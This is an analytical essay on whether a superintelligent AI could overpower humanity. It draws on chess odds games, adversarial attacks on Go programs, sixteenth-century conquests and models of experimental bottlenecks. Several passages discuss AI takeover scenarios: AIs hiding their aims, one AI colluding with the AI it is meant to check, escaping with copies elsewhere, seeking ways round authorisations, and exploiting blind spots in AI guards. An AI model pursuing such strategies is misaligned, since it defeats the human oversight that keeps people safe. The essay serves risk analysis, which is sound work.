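In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the concern should be power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. They think humanity owes its power to tools and institutions, not better brains, and that AI is another tool that increases what humans can do. If so, it would be wrong to compare a superintelligence with unaided people, since people would face it with AI systems of their own.

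The distinction exposes a weakness in the cavalry comparison. A modern army would beat the regiment of 1825 because it has aircraft and artillery, and an industry to supply them. A modern officer who arrived in 1825 with only knowledge would need years, money and many helpers before winning any battles with it. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, connected intelligence to technology more explicitly on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that a system as far above us as we are above ants could develop technologies we would struggle to imagine, and that these would in principle probably give it a decisive advantage. That advantage depends on whether the system can build the technologies before anyone stops it.

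*Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, uses the distinction to reject the futility claim altogether. It describes a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent starts with almost nothing against all the nations on Earth. The essay argues that no strategy wins this game consistently, because some positions are lost however well one plays them. Such positions exist, but the argument that a superintelligence would be in one depends on the assumption that it starts alone and with very little.

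Readers of the essay questioned both parts of that assumption. One pointed out that some individuals have come close to conquering the known world, though the examples, Genghis Khan and Alexander, both started as princes. Another thought that people would give AI control by coming to depend on it for their decisions. The AI would then not have to fight for resources, because people would already have given them to it. The second reply seems more serious, because companies build AI systems to use them, and have reason to give a system more access the more useful it is.

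Yudkowsky also doubts that friendly AIs would protect us, because he expects superintelligences to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. In his example, people ask one AI, which secretly wants only paperclips, to check the work of another, which secretly wants only staples. The second could commit itself to sharing the universe with the first in return for approval of its design. If each could verify the other's commitments by reasoning about its code, they could strike a bargain that humans could neither join nor detect. Kraus replies that aligning AI systems might be easier than this assumes, and that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. They therefore disagree about how trustworthy people can make their AI systems, and more reliable systems would narrow the gap that people actually face.

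The futility claim requires only that an AI be superior in the abilities that decide conflicts, not that there be a general scale of intelligence. This answers the objection in Persuasion's essay, which rejects the idea of a gap because it regards intelligence as a subjective judgement, like beauty. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* makes the same argument with a chess program that misjudges certain drawn positions and still beats every human. An AI could likewise have lasting weaknesses and still win, unless people found a way to make the conflict depend on those weaknesses.

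### Limits on prediction

Skill helps very little with some tasks, because the difficulty lies in the world rather than in the person attempting them. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* asks how a machine could conquer the world if it can't even predict next week's weather. Forecasters do fairly well a week ahead, but longer forecasts are difficult because the atmosphere is *chaotic*: tiny errors in measuring its present state grow until they ruin the forecast.

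Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every 1.5 days. If the initial error is *e* and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *E*, it stays useful for

*T* = 1.5 × log₂(*E* / *e*) days

Suppose a superintelligence invents instruments a thousand times more accurate, so that *e* falls to a thousandth of its old value. Since 1,000 is about 2^10, the errors need about ten more doublings to reach *E*, and the forecast lasts about 15 days longer. Instruments a million times more accurate would add about 30 days. Extending the forecast by a year would take about 243 extra doublings, which would require measurements about 10^73 times more accurate. Greater intelligence can extend the forecast only by improving the measurements or by removing errors that come from today's imperfect models.

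If human affairs are chaotic in the same way, no mind could foresee how a war or an election would unfold over several years, and a plan that depended on such a forecast would fail. Many political events probably are chaotic, though nobody has measured a doubling time for them.

The usual reply is that an agent can choose plans that don't need long forecasts. One reader of the essay said that nobody has to predict the weather if their plan will work in any weather, and that chaotic systems can often be steered even when they can't be predicted. A passage in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an online discussion of a chess experiment, accepts that being smarter hardly helps anyone predict the weather a year ahead, but suggests that controlling the whole planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it that far ahead.

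Steering works by repeated correction. In the example above, an agent that measured the situation every day and corrected any error it found would never face one that had grown by more than about 60% since the last check. A thermostat keeps a room warm all winter this way, without forecasting anything. The agent still needs enough resources to make the corrections. It also has to act repeatedly over a long period, and each action gives people another chance to notice.

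A trade-off complicates the claim that defence would be futile. A slow takeover lets the AI correct its mistakes but is harder to hide, while a sudden strike is easier to hide but has to work the first time. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the book's comparison between controlling a superintelligence and landing a spacecraft on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the landing conditions in tests, so they don't find out whether they were right until the craft arrives. An AI planning to defeat humanity would have the same problem, since it could not rehearse against the real world. *AGI Ruin* itself observes that an AI ordered to destroy the world's advanced computer chips wouldn't get a thousand failed attempts, because people would notice. A superintelligence might overcome the difficulty by building in large safety margins, and it could choose when to strike,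 but the uncertainty would still affect both sides.

### Where people actually disagree

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Proponents of the "extinction doctrine" expect people to lose control of superintelligence and never regain it. Those of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first country or company to build it to keep control and overpower everyone else. Both groups think an enormous lead in AI makes resistance hopeless, but they disagree about who would hold the power. Proponents of the "replacement doctrine" reject the assumption that resistance would be hopeless. They expect AI to take over much human work without producing weapons that let one side prevail over all others. Andrea Miotti, a co-author, campaigns for a treaty banning superintelligence, so the classification doesn't come from a neutral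 party.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, December 2025, revised September 2026) covers nearly eight years of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Two language models broke down each guest's statements about AI into conclusions and their premises, and a third combined the results. The researchers then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments, including those of people who had never met, and looked for where they conflicted.

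On the risk of human extinction, it found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. Claims about causes made up 40% of the underlying disagreements but 29% of the premises. Forecasts made up 26% of the disagreements but 11% of the premises. Claims about present facts and claims about values each made up a smaller share of the disagreements than of the premises. The two sides mostly agree about what AI is like today and that extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about what will happen and why.

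Four speakers argued that an intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable, in six of the 115 chains of reasoning (about 5%) in the study's catalogue of pessimistic arguments. Twelve speakers argued, in 14 chains, that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity. On the optimistic side, three speakers argued that the danger depends on control rather than intelligence, and ten saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term.

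The count of six probably understates how much pessimists rely on the gap. The more common argument, that a "sufficiently capable" AI with the wrong goals overrides humanity, depends on the assumption that enough capability guarantees victory. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated, and this may well often be one of them. The numbers also describe the guests of one podcast, not experts in general. The language models were good at extracting arguments, and two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains they checked. The models were less consistent at finding the exact point of conflict, on which the first two agreed about 60% of the time.

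In one comparison, the study contrasts the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, an optimist, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep up, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulative AIs much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks permanent safety would require something like the most complex software ever written, kept free of errors for a century or more. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether other AI systems could help people recover if those measures failed.

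## How large an advantage in resources can outweigh a gap in skill?

A fight between humanity and a newly built advanced AI would be closer to an *odds game* of chess, in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces, than to a standard game. Chess players normally start with equal forces, whereas people would hold the armies, the power stations and the computers the AI runs on. Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, leaves out this advantage when he compares the fight to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. He sees little point in working through the details, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

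### One amateur against Stockfish

The blogger titotal, who reports Miles's comparison in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, tested it by playing Stockfish 14, a program with an estimated rating of 3549. He put his own rating at about 1100. The Elo formula gives him about 1 chance in 1.3 million when both sides have equal forces. He then removed pieces from Stockfish's side. Players usually count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine, so each side normally starts with 39.

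| Stockfish plays without | Material, titotal to Stockfish | Titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 to 30 | lost 1 game in 10 |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | won 2 games in 4 |
| Rook | 39 to 34 | won 1 game in about 50 |
| Knight | 39 to 36 | lost every game |

He tried to avoid blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. At queen odds he began with 30% more material than Stockfish. Once both sides had traded off their knights and bishops, he had 27 points of material to Stockfish's 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

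The results don't follow the point count closely. Two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, yet titotal won half his games at two-bishop odds and about 2% at rook odds. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game. During the opening, he was in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces, and by the time his extra rook could come into play, he had normally lost most of his lead. A country whose large army takes months to mobilise would have the same trouble against a fast opponent.

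Titotal concluded that there is always some imbalance in resources too great for intelligence to overcome. He didn't claim to know how large that imbalance would have to be in a conflict with an AI, but he thought 30% more people would be nowhere near enough, since human generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered.

### An engine that expects mistakes

Several readers objected that Stockfish is bad at this kind of game. It chooses the move that works best against perfect replies, but without a queen every move loses to them, so its search gives little preference to a move that would confuse a human over one that merely loses slowly. One reader had noticed that in lost endgames it moves its king away to delay checkmate as long as possible, which leaves its other pieces undefended and makes the win easier. Human experts do better. Another reader said that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura,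 who is hundreds of points weaker than Stockfish, once reached a rating of 2500 on a chess website while giving up his queen early in every game.

Volunteers have since turned Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program based on a neural network, into the kind of opponent these readers had in mind. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the team made a version of it play without a knight against a second program that imitates strong human players, then trained the network on those games. That way, the network could learn which positions people tend to get wrong.

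The resulting style is odd by normal standards. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that the side with less material must often accept falling further behind, for instance by sacrificing pawns. Leela also avoids even exchanges. Larry Kaufman, another grandmaster, who runs Leela's odds programs on his home computers, explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. This is titotal's arithmetic applied to the side with less material.

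In 2024 the new network played 18 games at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus ten seconds a move. It won 14, drew two and lost two, scoring 83% of the points. The best previous result at this speed that Marcogio9 knew of was 33%, by another top program, Komodo Dragon, in three matches against grandmasters. An improvement of that size is unlikely to be luck, although the opponents were different and the Lenderman match was unofficial.

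Slower games with money at stake are a stricter test. In November 2025, strong players met at a club in Jerusalem to play the odds programs online, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move and prizes for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five of the 31 games it started without a rook. The average human rating was 2166, and Leela's score corresponds to a rating of 2321, the strength of a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster. Leela played quickly and handled up to 12 games at once on a single home computer.

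No human won with an accuracy below 97%, as the chess site Lichess measures it, and some lost with 90% to 92%. These figures make winning sound harder than it is, because Lichess calculates accuracy from how much each move lowers the player's chances of winning. Anyone who starts a rook ahead and keeps the advantage will therefore score very high almost automatically. When humans lose, Leela wins back the resource advantage a little at a time until one serious error makes the position nearly equal, and smaller errors then decide the game.

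Humans do much worse when they have less time. In blitz games, mostly with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move, Leela played without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50. It won 39 games, drew 11 and lost nine, a performance rating of about 2909. Leela moves quickly in slow games too, so the difference of roughly 600 points between its performances in slow and blitz games mostly reflects how much the extra time helped the humans.

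In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Kaufman then allowed players an extra second per move, and after several more days Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize with 20 points to Leela's 14. He had lost on his first day, and said that practice against the full queen-odds program had helped him a lot. Nobody else reached an equal score at that speed, although Leela was using a network trained for a different handicap.

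These results greatly limit what titotal's experiment can show. By his figures, playing without a queen lowered Stockfish's rating by about 2,800 points. Against Leela at queen odds, a person needs a rating of roughly 2400, close to international master level, to break even in blitz. If Leela at full strength is about as good as Stockfish, playing without a queen lowers its rating by only about 1,100 points. Even if the drop would be 600 points larger in slower games, the same advantage was worth some 1,000 points less against an opponent trained to overcome it. People who test their defences against an AI that isn't trying to beat them could overestimate those defences by a similar margin.

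Titotal's broader conclusion still holds. Leela will also play without its bishops and knights, a handicap of 12 points. Someone who had played only about 15 normal games of chess beat it with that handicap after about nine attempts. Some handicaps are still too great for Leela to overcome, but they are larger than most players would have guessed a few years ago.

### How much an advantage is worth

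A missing piece matters more between strong players than between weak ones. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* quotes estimates by Kaufman of how much stronger a player has to be to give away a knight and still break even:

| Player without a knight | Equal opponent | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

In chess, an extra knight makes up for a rating gap of around 1,000 points near the level of an international master, but perhaps only 50 for average eight-year-olds. Beginners lose pieces by accident every few moves, so an extra knight at the start hardly affects who wins, whereas an expert keeps the knight and uses it. When Titotal was a child, his father used to beat him while playing without a queen, because Titotal didn't yet know how to use his extra one. The value of people's advantage over an AI in money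 and weapons would likewise depend on how competently they used it, and a disorganised government might get very little from a huge advantage.

Most of the evidence on Leela comes from casual online games, of which its odds programs had played more than a million by December 2025. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* analyses part of this record and suggests that it may overstate the program's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who lose keep trying. If one player wins five games and moves on, and another with the same rating loses 45 before giving up, humans win only 10% of the combined games. People also tend to copy Leela's fast pace, and may resign early because the games don't affect their ratings. The Jerusalem results largely avoid these problems, though 31 games is a small sample.

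### Blind spots in Go

In Go, a far weaker player can beat a superhuman program without any extra resources. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo is the strongest freely available Go program. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a rival program that researchers trained only to beat KataGo, and it wins more than 97% of the time. The rival builds a small group in the middle of the board, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo rates its position as safe and passes up many chances to save the ring.

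The rival is otherwise a terrible player, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that amateurs beat it easily. So an amateur beats the rival, the rival beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. No single scale can represent this circle, because a rating that put KataGo above the amateur and the amateur above the rival would predict that KataGo beats the rival. Amateurs can also learn the rival's trick and use it themselves, and it works on at least five other superhuman Go programs.

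*Liberties* are the empty points next to a group of stones, and a group without any is captured. According to an explanation in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, the networks may have learned to estimate liberties by passing a count from each stone to its neighbours. This works in more than 99.9% of positions, but when the stones form a ring, the count can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again. The explanation attributes this partly to the use of convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board.

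Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that idea by training a program with a different design, a transformer. It lost to the same trick. They now suspect the cause is that these programs learn by playing against themselves. Training does not push a program to correct a mistake that no opponent punishes.

Training KataGo against the trick helped only for a while. Its developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings, and the retrained program no longer lost to the original rival. Researchers then trained new rivals, one of which won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched far more deeply than it needs to for superhuman play. Another used an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no benefit. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games, though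 KataGo searched much less deeply in those games. Training that rival took only 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it at the deepest search they tested. They trained another attacker from an early starting point with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. It won 81% of games when the defender searched shallowly but only 4% when the defender searched more deeply, so deeper search protects against some attacks. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the research, adds that new attacks take more resources to find than they did against the undefended program.

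As of May 2024, the weakness was harder to exploit but remained. Later versions of KataGo may be less vulnerable. In 2026 the Korean champion Shin Jin-seo also beat KataGo in two games out of three, with a head start of two stones and apparently without exploiting the weakness.

The researchers who found these attacks had a big advantage, because they could play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked and look up how it would evaluate any position. A company that holds a copy of its own AI could search it for blind spots in a similar way before anything went wrong. An AI that had escaped and kept learning would be a harder target. Defenders who rely on AI guards are also at risk, because a guard that is excellent on average may have a blind spot that a much weaker attacker can find with few resources.

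### Small forces that conquered empires

Small forces have sometimes beaten vastly larger societies. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three cases from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and within about two years had conquered the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting, although the emperor had an army of some 40,000 nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. In several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

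Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of this, and suspects experience explains the rest. European ships, armour and guns were better, but men in armour could still be killed and gunpowder ran short. The Portuguese had been taking ports along the African coast for over a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The invaders had learned whom to take hostage and when they could get away with breaking a promise, while the people they attacked had never dealt with such an enemy. If he is right, an AI might need only a modest lead in cunning over the people it faced, and no miraculous technology.

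He admits that he is not a historian and first heard of Afonso on the day he started writing. His claim that the conquerors' successes weren't a few lucky cases among many failures is doubtful. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that tried to arrest Cortés in 1520, later marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them survived. Narváez had much the same equipment and background as Cortés, but he found no empire with a ruler he could seize and no large body of discontented subjects to recruit.

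Cortés did find such people, and by the final assault in 1521 he was no longer heavily outnumbered. He had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. His skill lay in acquiring resources, and it would be misleading to call this a victory by 500 men over millions. A reader of Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another summary for the reading group on Bostrom's book, raised the role of local rebels, and Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have human allies too. A takeover might look like a war between groups of people, one of them advised by the AI, and the AI might be in charge by the time the war ended.

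Disease is a more serious objection. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, killed the emperor and his heir, and set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Mexico it arrived after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage. It killed his allies as well as his enemies, but Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives it as much weight in the fall of the capital as military resources and strategy. One critic argued that researchers should therefore treat these conquests as a lesson about AI-made pandemics rather than clever strategy.

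Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had reduced the Americans' strength by 90%, a force outnumbered 10,000 to one would still have been outnumbered 1,000 to one. His critic replied that a society which loses that many people also loses its rulers, its harvests and its chain of command, so its ability to resist falls by much more than 90%. The critic is probably right, at least for the first few years. Disease played no part in Afonso's success, but he wanted ports and didn't try to conquer the large states behind them. The three cases are good evidence that a small group can win by exploiting a society's divisions, especially during a disaster, but much weaker evidence that it can overcome a healthy and united society.

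### What chess leaves out

Cortés's methods have no counterpart in chess, where pieces never change sides. Chess players also see the whole board and know that a game has begun. If an AI hid its aims, people wouldn't know that a conflict had begun, and one reader of titotal's essay argued that detecting the deception is itself a contest of intelligence. Chess players also can't invent new pieces during a game. Titotal accepted that secrets, betrayal and invention would all favour the more intelligent side.

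Turn-taking favours the slower side, because Leela has to wait for its opponent to move however fast it calculates. The Jerusalem players could spend several minutes on a difficult decision. In a real conflict, a fast AI could act many times before a committee had met once. The figure of about 600 rating points is the closest we have to a measurement of how much worse people perform when rushed, but it comes from games in which both sides still made the same number of moves.

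Other differences favour people. Leela learned to trap humans by playing many games against imitations of them. An AI planning a takeover couldn't rehearse the whole conflict this way, though it might learn a lot about people from their writing and from conversations with its users. An AI discovered early would also still depend on people for electricity and hardware, so they might be able to shut it down, an option a losing chess player doesn't have. "It's somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm," titotal wrote. This assumes that people know which server farm to hit and agree to hit it, and that the AI has no copies elsewhere.

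People might also need only a draw. In Jerusalem, the human players won or drew 13 of the 31 rook-odds games, or 42%. But humanity might have to survive many such contests, and at that rate the chance of surviving ten in a row would be about 1 in 6,000. The players could also lose and try again. Titotal lost dozens of games at rook odds before he won one, and Xiong worked out how to win only after a losing day.

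Titotal suggested that people working with a less intelligent but controllable AI might defeat a much more intelligent one. Kaufman's chess estimates give this some support. An extra knight makes up for a gap of only 200 rating points when the weaker player is a beginner, but 600 when the weaker player is a good club player. If better advice has a similar effect on governments, a trustworthy AI would both narrow the gap in skill and let people's existing resources make up for a larger gap.

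## How far can faster or better thinking replace experiments?

The *experimental bottleneck* is the limit on the speed of research that comes from the time physical tests take, however fast the researcher thinks. A chemist who wants to know whether a new compound is stable usually has to make some and wait, whereas a chess program can examine millions of positions by computation alone.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and researchers spend 30 of them waiting for test results. A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster would get through the other 70 days of work in about ten minutes, but it would still have to wait 30 days. If *w* is the share of the time spent waiting and *s* is the increase in the speed of thought, then

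speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

With *w* = 0.3 and *s* = 10,000, the project goes 3.3 times faster, and thinking a million times faster would barely increase that. Reducing the waiting helps far more. If tests took up only 1% of the time, the same thinking speed would make the project go 99 times faster.

The figure of 10,000 comes from MIRI's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, which suggests it as a likely minimum for a superintelligence on existing hardware. MIRI accepts the arithmetic. Another page on its book's website, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, compares research to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, and no car could cut it to less than an hour. But MIRI expects a superintelligence to find ways to avoid most of the waiting, so that tests would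 slow it only a little. The dispute is therefore about how far thinking can reduce *w*.

### Choosing what to test

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, tries to put a limit on the benefit of better thinking. He has in mind scenarios where an AI gains overwhelming power within a couple of weeks by inventing something. He treats intelligence as skill at picking which hypothesis to test next.

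A fraction *r* of the available hypotheses are productive, meaning that testing one would yield a real advance. With probability β the researcher spots the best of them. Otherwise the researcher picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. The chance that a given test pays off is therefore

β + (1 − β)*r*

A test takes equally long whoever runs it, so the speed-up from better choices is the ratio of two such terms:

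speed-up = [β_high + (1 − β_high)*r*] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)*r*]

For a researcher with β = 0.9 and another with β = 0.1, this gives:

| Productive share *r* | Success per test, β = 0.9 | Success per test, β = 0.1 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 |
| near 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 |

The speed-up can never exceed β_high/β_low, which is 9 here, however difficult the subject.

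How restrictive this limit is depends almost entirely on the weaker researcher's success rate. A perfect chooser succeeds with every test, so its speed-up over human scientists is the number of tests they run for each success. That is 10 if one test in ten works and 1,000 if one in a thousand does. Luuk's value of 0.1 for a "regular" researcher is an assumption, not a measurement of real scientists.

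Luuk also simulated the process. A simulated researcher starts with some of 100 possible discoveries already made and looks for the rest, one test at a time. Some hypotheses become testable only after others have been confirmed, and in most scenarios many of the candidates are duds. A digital test takes one unit of time and a physical test takes 100. In two scenarios, ten key steps also need authorisation, which makes them 20 times slower in the digital domain and five times slower in the physical one. Luuk ran each of six scenarios 100 times at each of five levels of β. These are the average times to make every discovery within reach:

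| Scenario | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | Perfect chooser | Advantage of 0.9 over 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known, no added duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| 70% known, three duds per real candidate | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital, 10% known | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisations | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical, 10% known | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorisations | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

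Even a perfect chooser needs 902 units in the physical domain, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. This gap follows almost directly from the decision to make physical tests 100 times as long, so it is not evidence for or against a bottleneck in real laboratories.

In the first two rows, adding duds raises the better chooser's advantage from 1.8 to 7.5, even though the better chooser itself takes slightly longer. The advantage grows only because the ordinary researcher wastes more tests. An AI could therefore be far ahead of human scientists and still make slow progress in calendar time. Luuk considers this a dilemma for anyone who expects a fast takeoff through physical invention, because intelligence adds little if the remaining problems are easy, and somebody still has to run the tests if they are hard.

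In the digital domain, authorisations cut the better chooser's (β = 0.9) speed advantage over a nearly random chooser from a factor of 77.2 to 18.0, and over the ordinary researcher from 8.6 to 2.8. Luuk concludes that authorisations slow intelligent agents disproportionately. That is true relative to each agent's original time, but authorisations add about 41 units of time for the better chooser and about 56 for the ordinary researcher, and the better chooser still finishes first. The simulation gives the agent no way to get round an authorisation, which a real AI might look for.

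### What would break the bound?

β can't go above 1, because it is a probability. Moving from 0.9 to 1 makes the simulated researcher at most 1.12 times as fast, and Luuk reads this as a sign that further intelligence would have little left to contribute. But β only measures how well someone chooses among the tests on offer. A mind that always chose perfectly could still gain by changing the tests.

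A superintelligence could exceed the bound by inventing shorter tests. If its tests took a fifth of the time, its advantage at *r* = 0.1 would rise from 4.8 to 24, well above the supposed ceiling of 9. Luuk replies that developing and checking a new method also takes time. That is true, but it only has to be done once. Suppose a project needs nine tests of 100 days each, one after another. Spending 200 days on a method that cuts each test to ten days would reduce the total from 900 days to 290. With fifty tests, the total would fall from 5,000 days to 700. Luuk acknowledges that his simulation doesn't capture this.

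MIRI gives the Human Genome Project as a real example of how much better methods can speed up research. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment. The project still took 13 years because these improvements came late.

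Learning more from each test would also break the bound. In the simulation, every test gives a yes or no about one hypothesis. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 hypotheses is true and nobody has any idea which. Checking them one by one takes about 512 tests on average. Someone who can devise tests that each rule out half of the remaining candidates needs only ten. Both researchers have a β of 0, so neither has an advantage under Luuk's formula, yet the second is about 51 times as fast. Luuk argues that richer tests would add little because his perfect chooser already needs almost the fewest tests possible, but that minimum applies only if each test settles a single hypothesis.

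MIRI expects a fast mind to run many complicated tests at once and then untangle the results, because analysis takes it so little time. Engineers already do something similar with space probes. Launches are so expensive that they pack in as many experiments as they can, along with general-purpose instruments that they can redirect from Earth.

Running tests side by side reduces the total time, but it also reduces the advantage of intelligence, because a laboratory that can test every candidate at once hardly needs to choose well. Rounds that depend on earlier results still have to run in sequence. Twenty rounds of a week each take 20 weeks, however fast anyone thinks. If better planning cut this to five rounds of a day each, they would take less than a week. Luuk replies that extra equipment can't shorten a test that has to run for a long time, and that people could withhold the resources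 and permissions a very large testing programme would need.

MIRI also suggests skipping some tests by building a device that works whichever of the top ten guesses is right. Its example is the GPS satellites, which carried one clock setting that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This is practical when there are few unknowns. A device with three unknowns and ten possible answers to each would have to work for 1,000 combinations, and the right one would have to be among them.

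Luuk accepts two large exceptions to his argument. Software tests can run in moments, so the need for experiments offers little protection against an AI that could do enough damage through computers alone. It also doesn't help if existing knowledge is sufficient for a catastrophe and an AI only has to combine it.

### The falling apple

Yudkowsky has made a much bolder claim about how far thought can replace observation. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, an Earth where people as smart as Einstein are common receives a signal from the stars at one bit per second. The first picture, of about 4.2 million bits, takes a month and a half to arrive, and the next doesn't begin for ten years. After three pictures, the physicists have a good theory of motion in the senders' five-dimensional world. Their own world turns out to be a simulation, and their descendants eventually talk their way out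 of it.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. A superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam, he wrote, would think of general relativity by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would be seriously considering Einstein's.

The story is right that each extra bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty perfectly chosen bits would be enough to pick one theory out of a million. But the same passage adds that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. For a falling apple, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by roughly one part in a billion. A webcam can't detect a difference that small, so its pictures can't favour either theory, however cleverly anyone analyses them.

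Titotal, the blogger from the chess experiment and a computational physicist, wrote a long reply to the passage. He points out that two falling apples attract each other far too weakly for anyone to see. Over ten seconds, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre towards the other, and a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. They appear to fall side by side, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To measure this kind of attraction in the laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built experiment with a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

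Each extra frame of the same fall also adds less than the last, and other theories explain the frames equally well. For example, the camera could be in an accelerating spaceship. At the end of his post, titotal reveals that the apple and grass he had shown readers were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

He asks whether the AI would rate these theories as likely, but Yudkowsky's passage claims only that it would think of them. Inventing general relativity early seems quite plausible for a very capable mind. The spaceship explanation supports this, because Einstein started from the similarity between gravity and acceleration. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI added that Newton's theory is itself strange, as it requires gravity to act instantly at any distance. But having good reason to rely on a theory, rather than just thinking of it,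 requires observations that the rival theories predict differently.

MIRI makes a more modest argument from the real history of relativity. Eight years passed before astronomers tested Einstein's theory on new data, during the solar eclipse of 1919. MIRI says the wait did not delay any real progress, because the theory already explained the drift in Mercury's orbit.

The eight years run from 1911, when Einstein's unfinished theory predicted only half the correct bending of starlight. He doubled the prediction in 1915 by further reasoning, before anyone had successfully measured the bending. This is an impressive example of reasoning replacing a test, but an engineer who had relied on the 1911 figure would have been wrong by a factor of two. Einstein could do without a new test because well over a century of telescope observations had already provided the evidence from Mercury.

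An AI trained on human writing doesn't need to rediscover relativity, and titotal agrees that a real system would be far less constrained than one with a few frames of video. It would still need experiments to learn facts that nobody has recorded and that it can't in practice work out from known theory. Luuk gives the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but could not confirm until 2012.

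### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between these two. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks how much such intelligence would add to what is already there, as an economist might ask about labour. For example, hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes.

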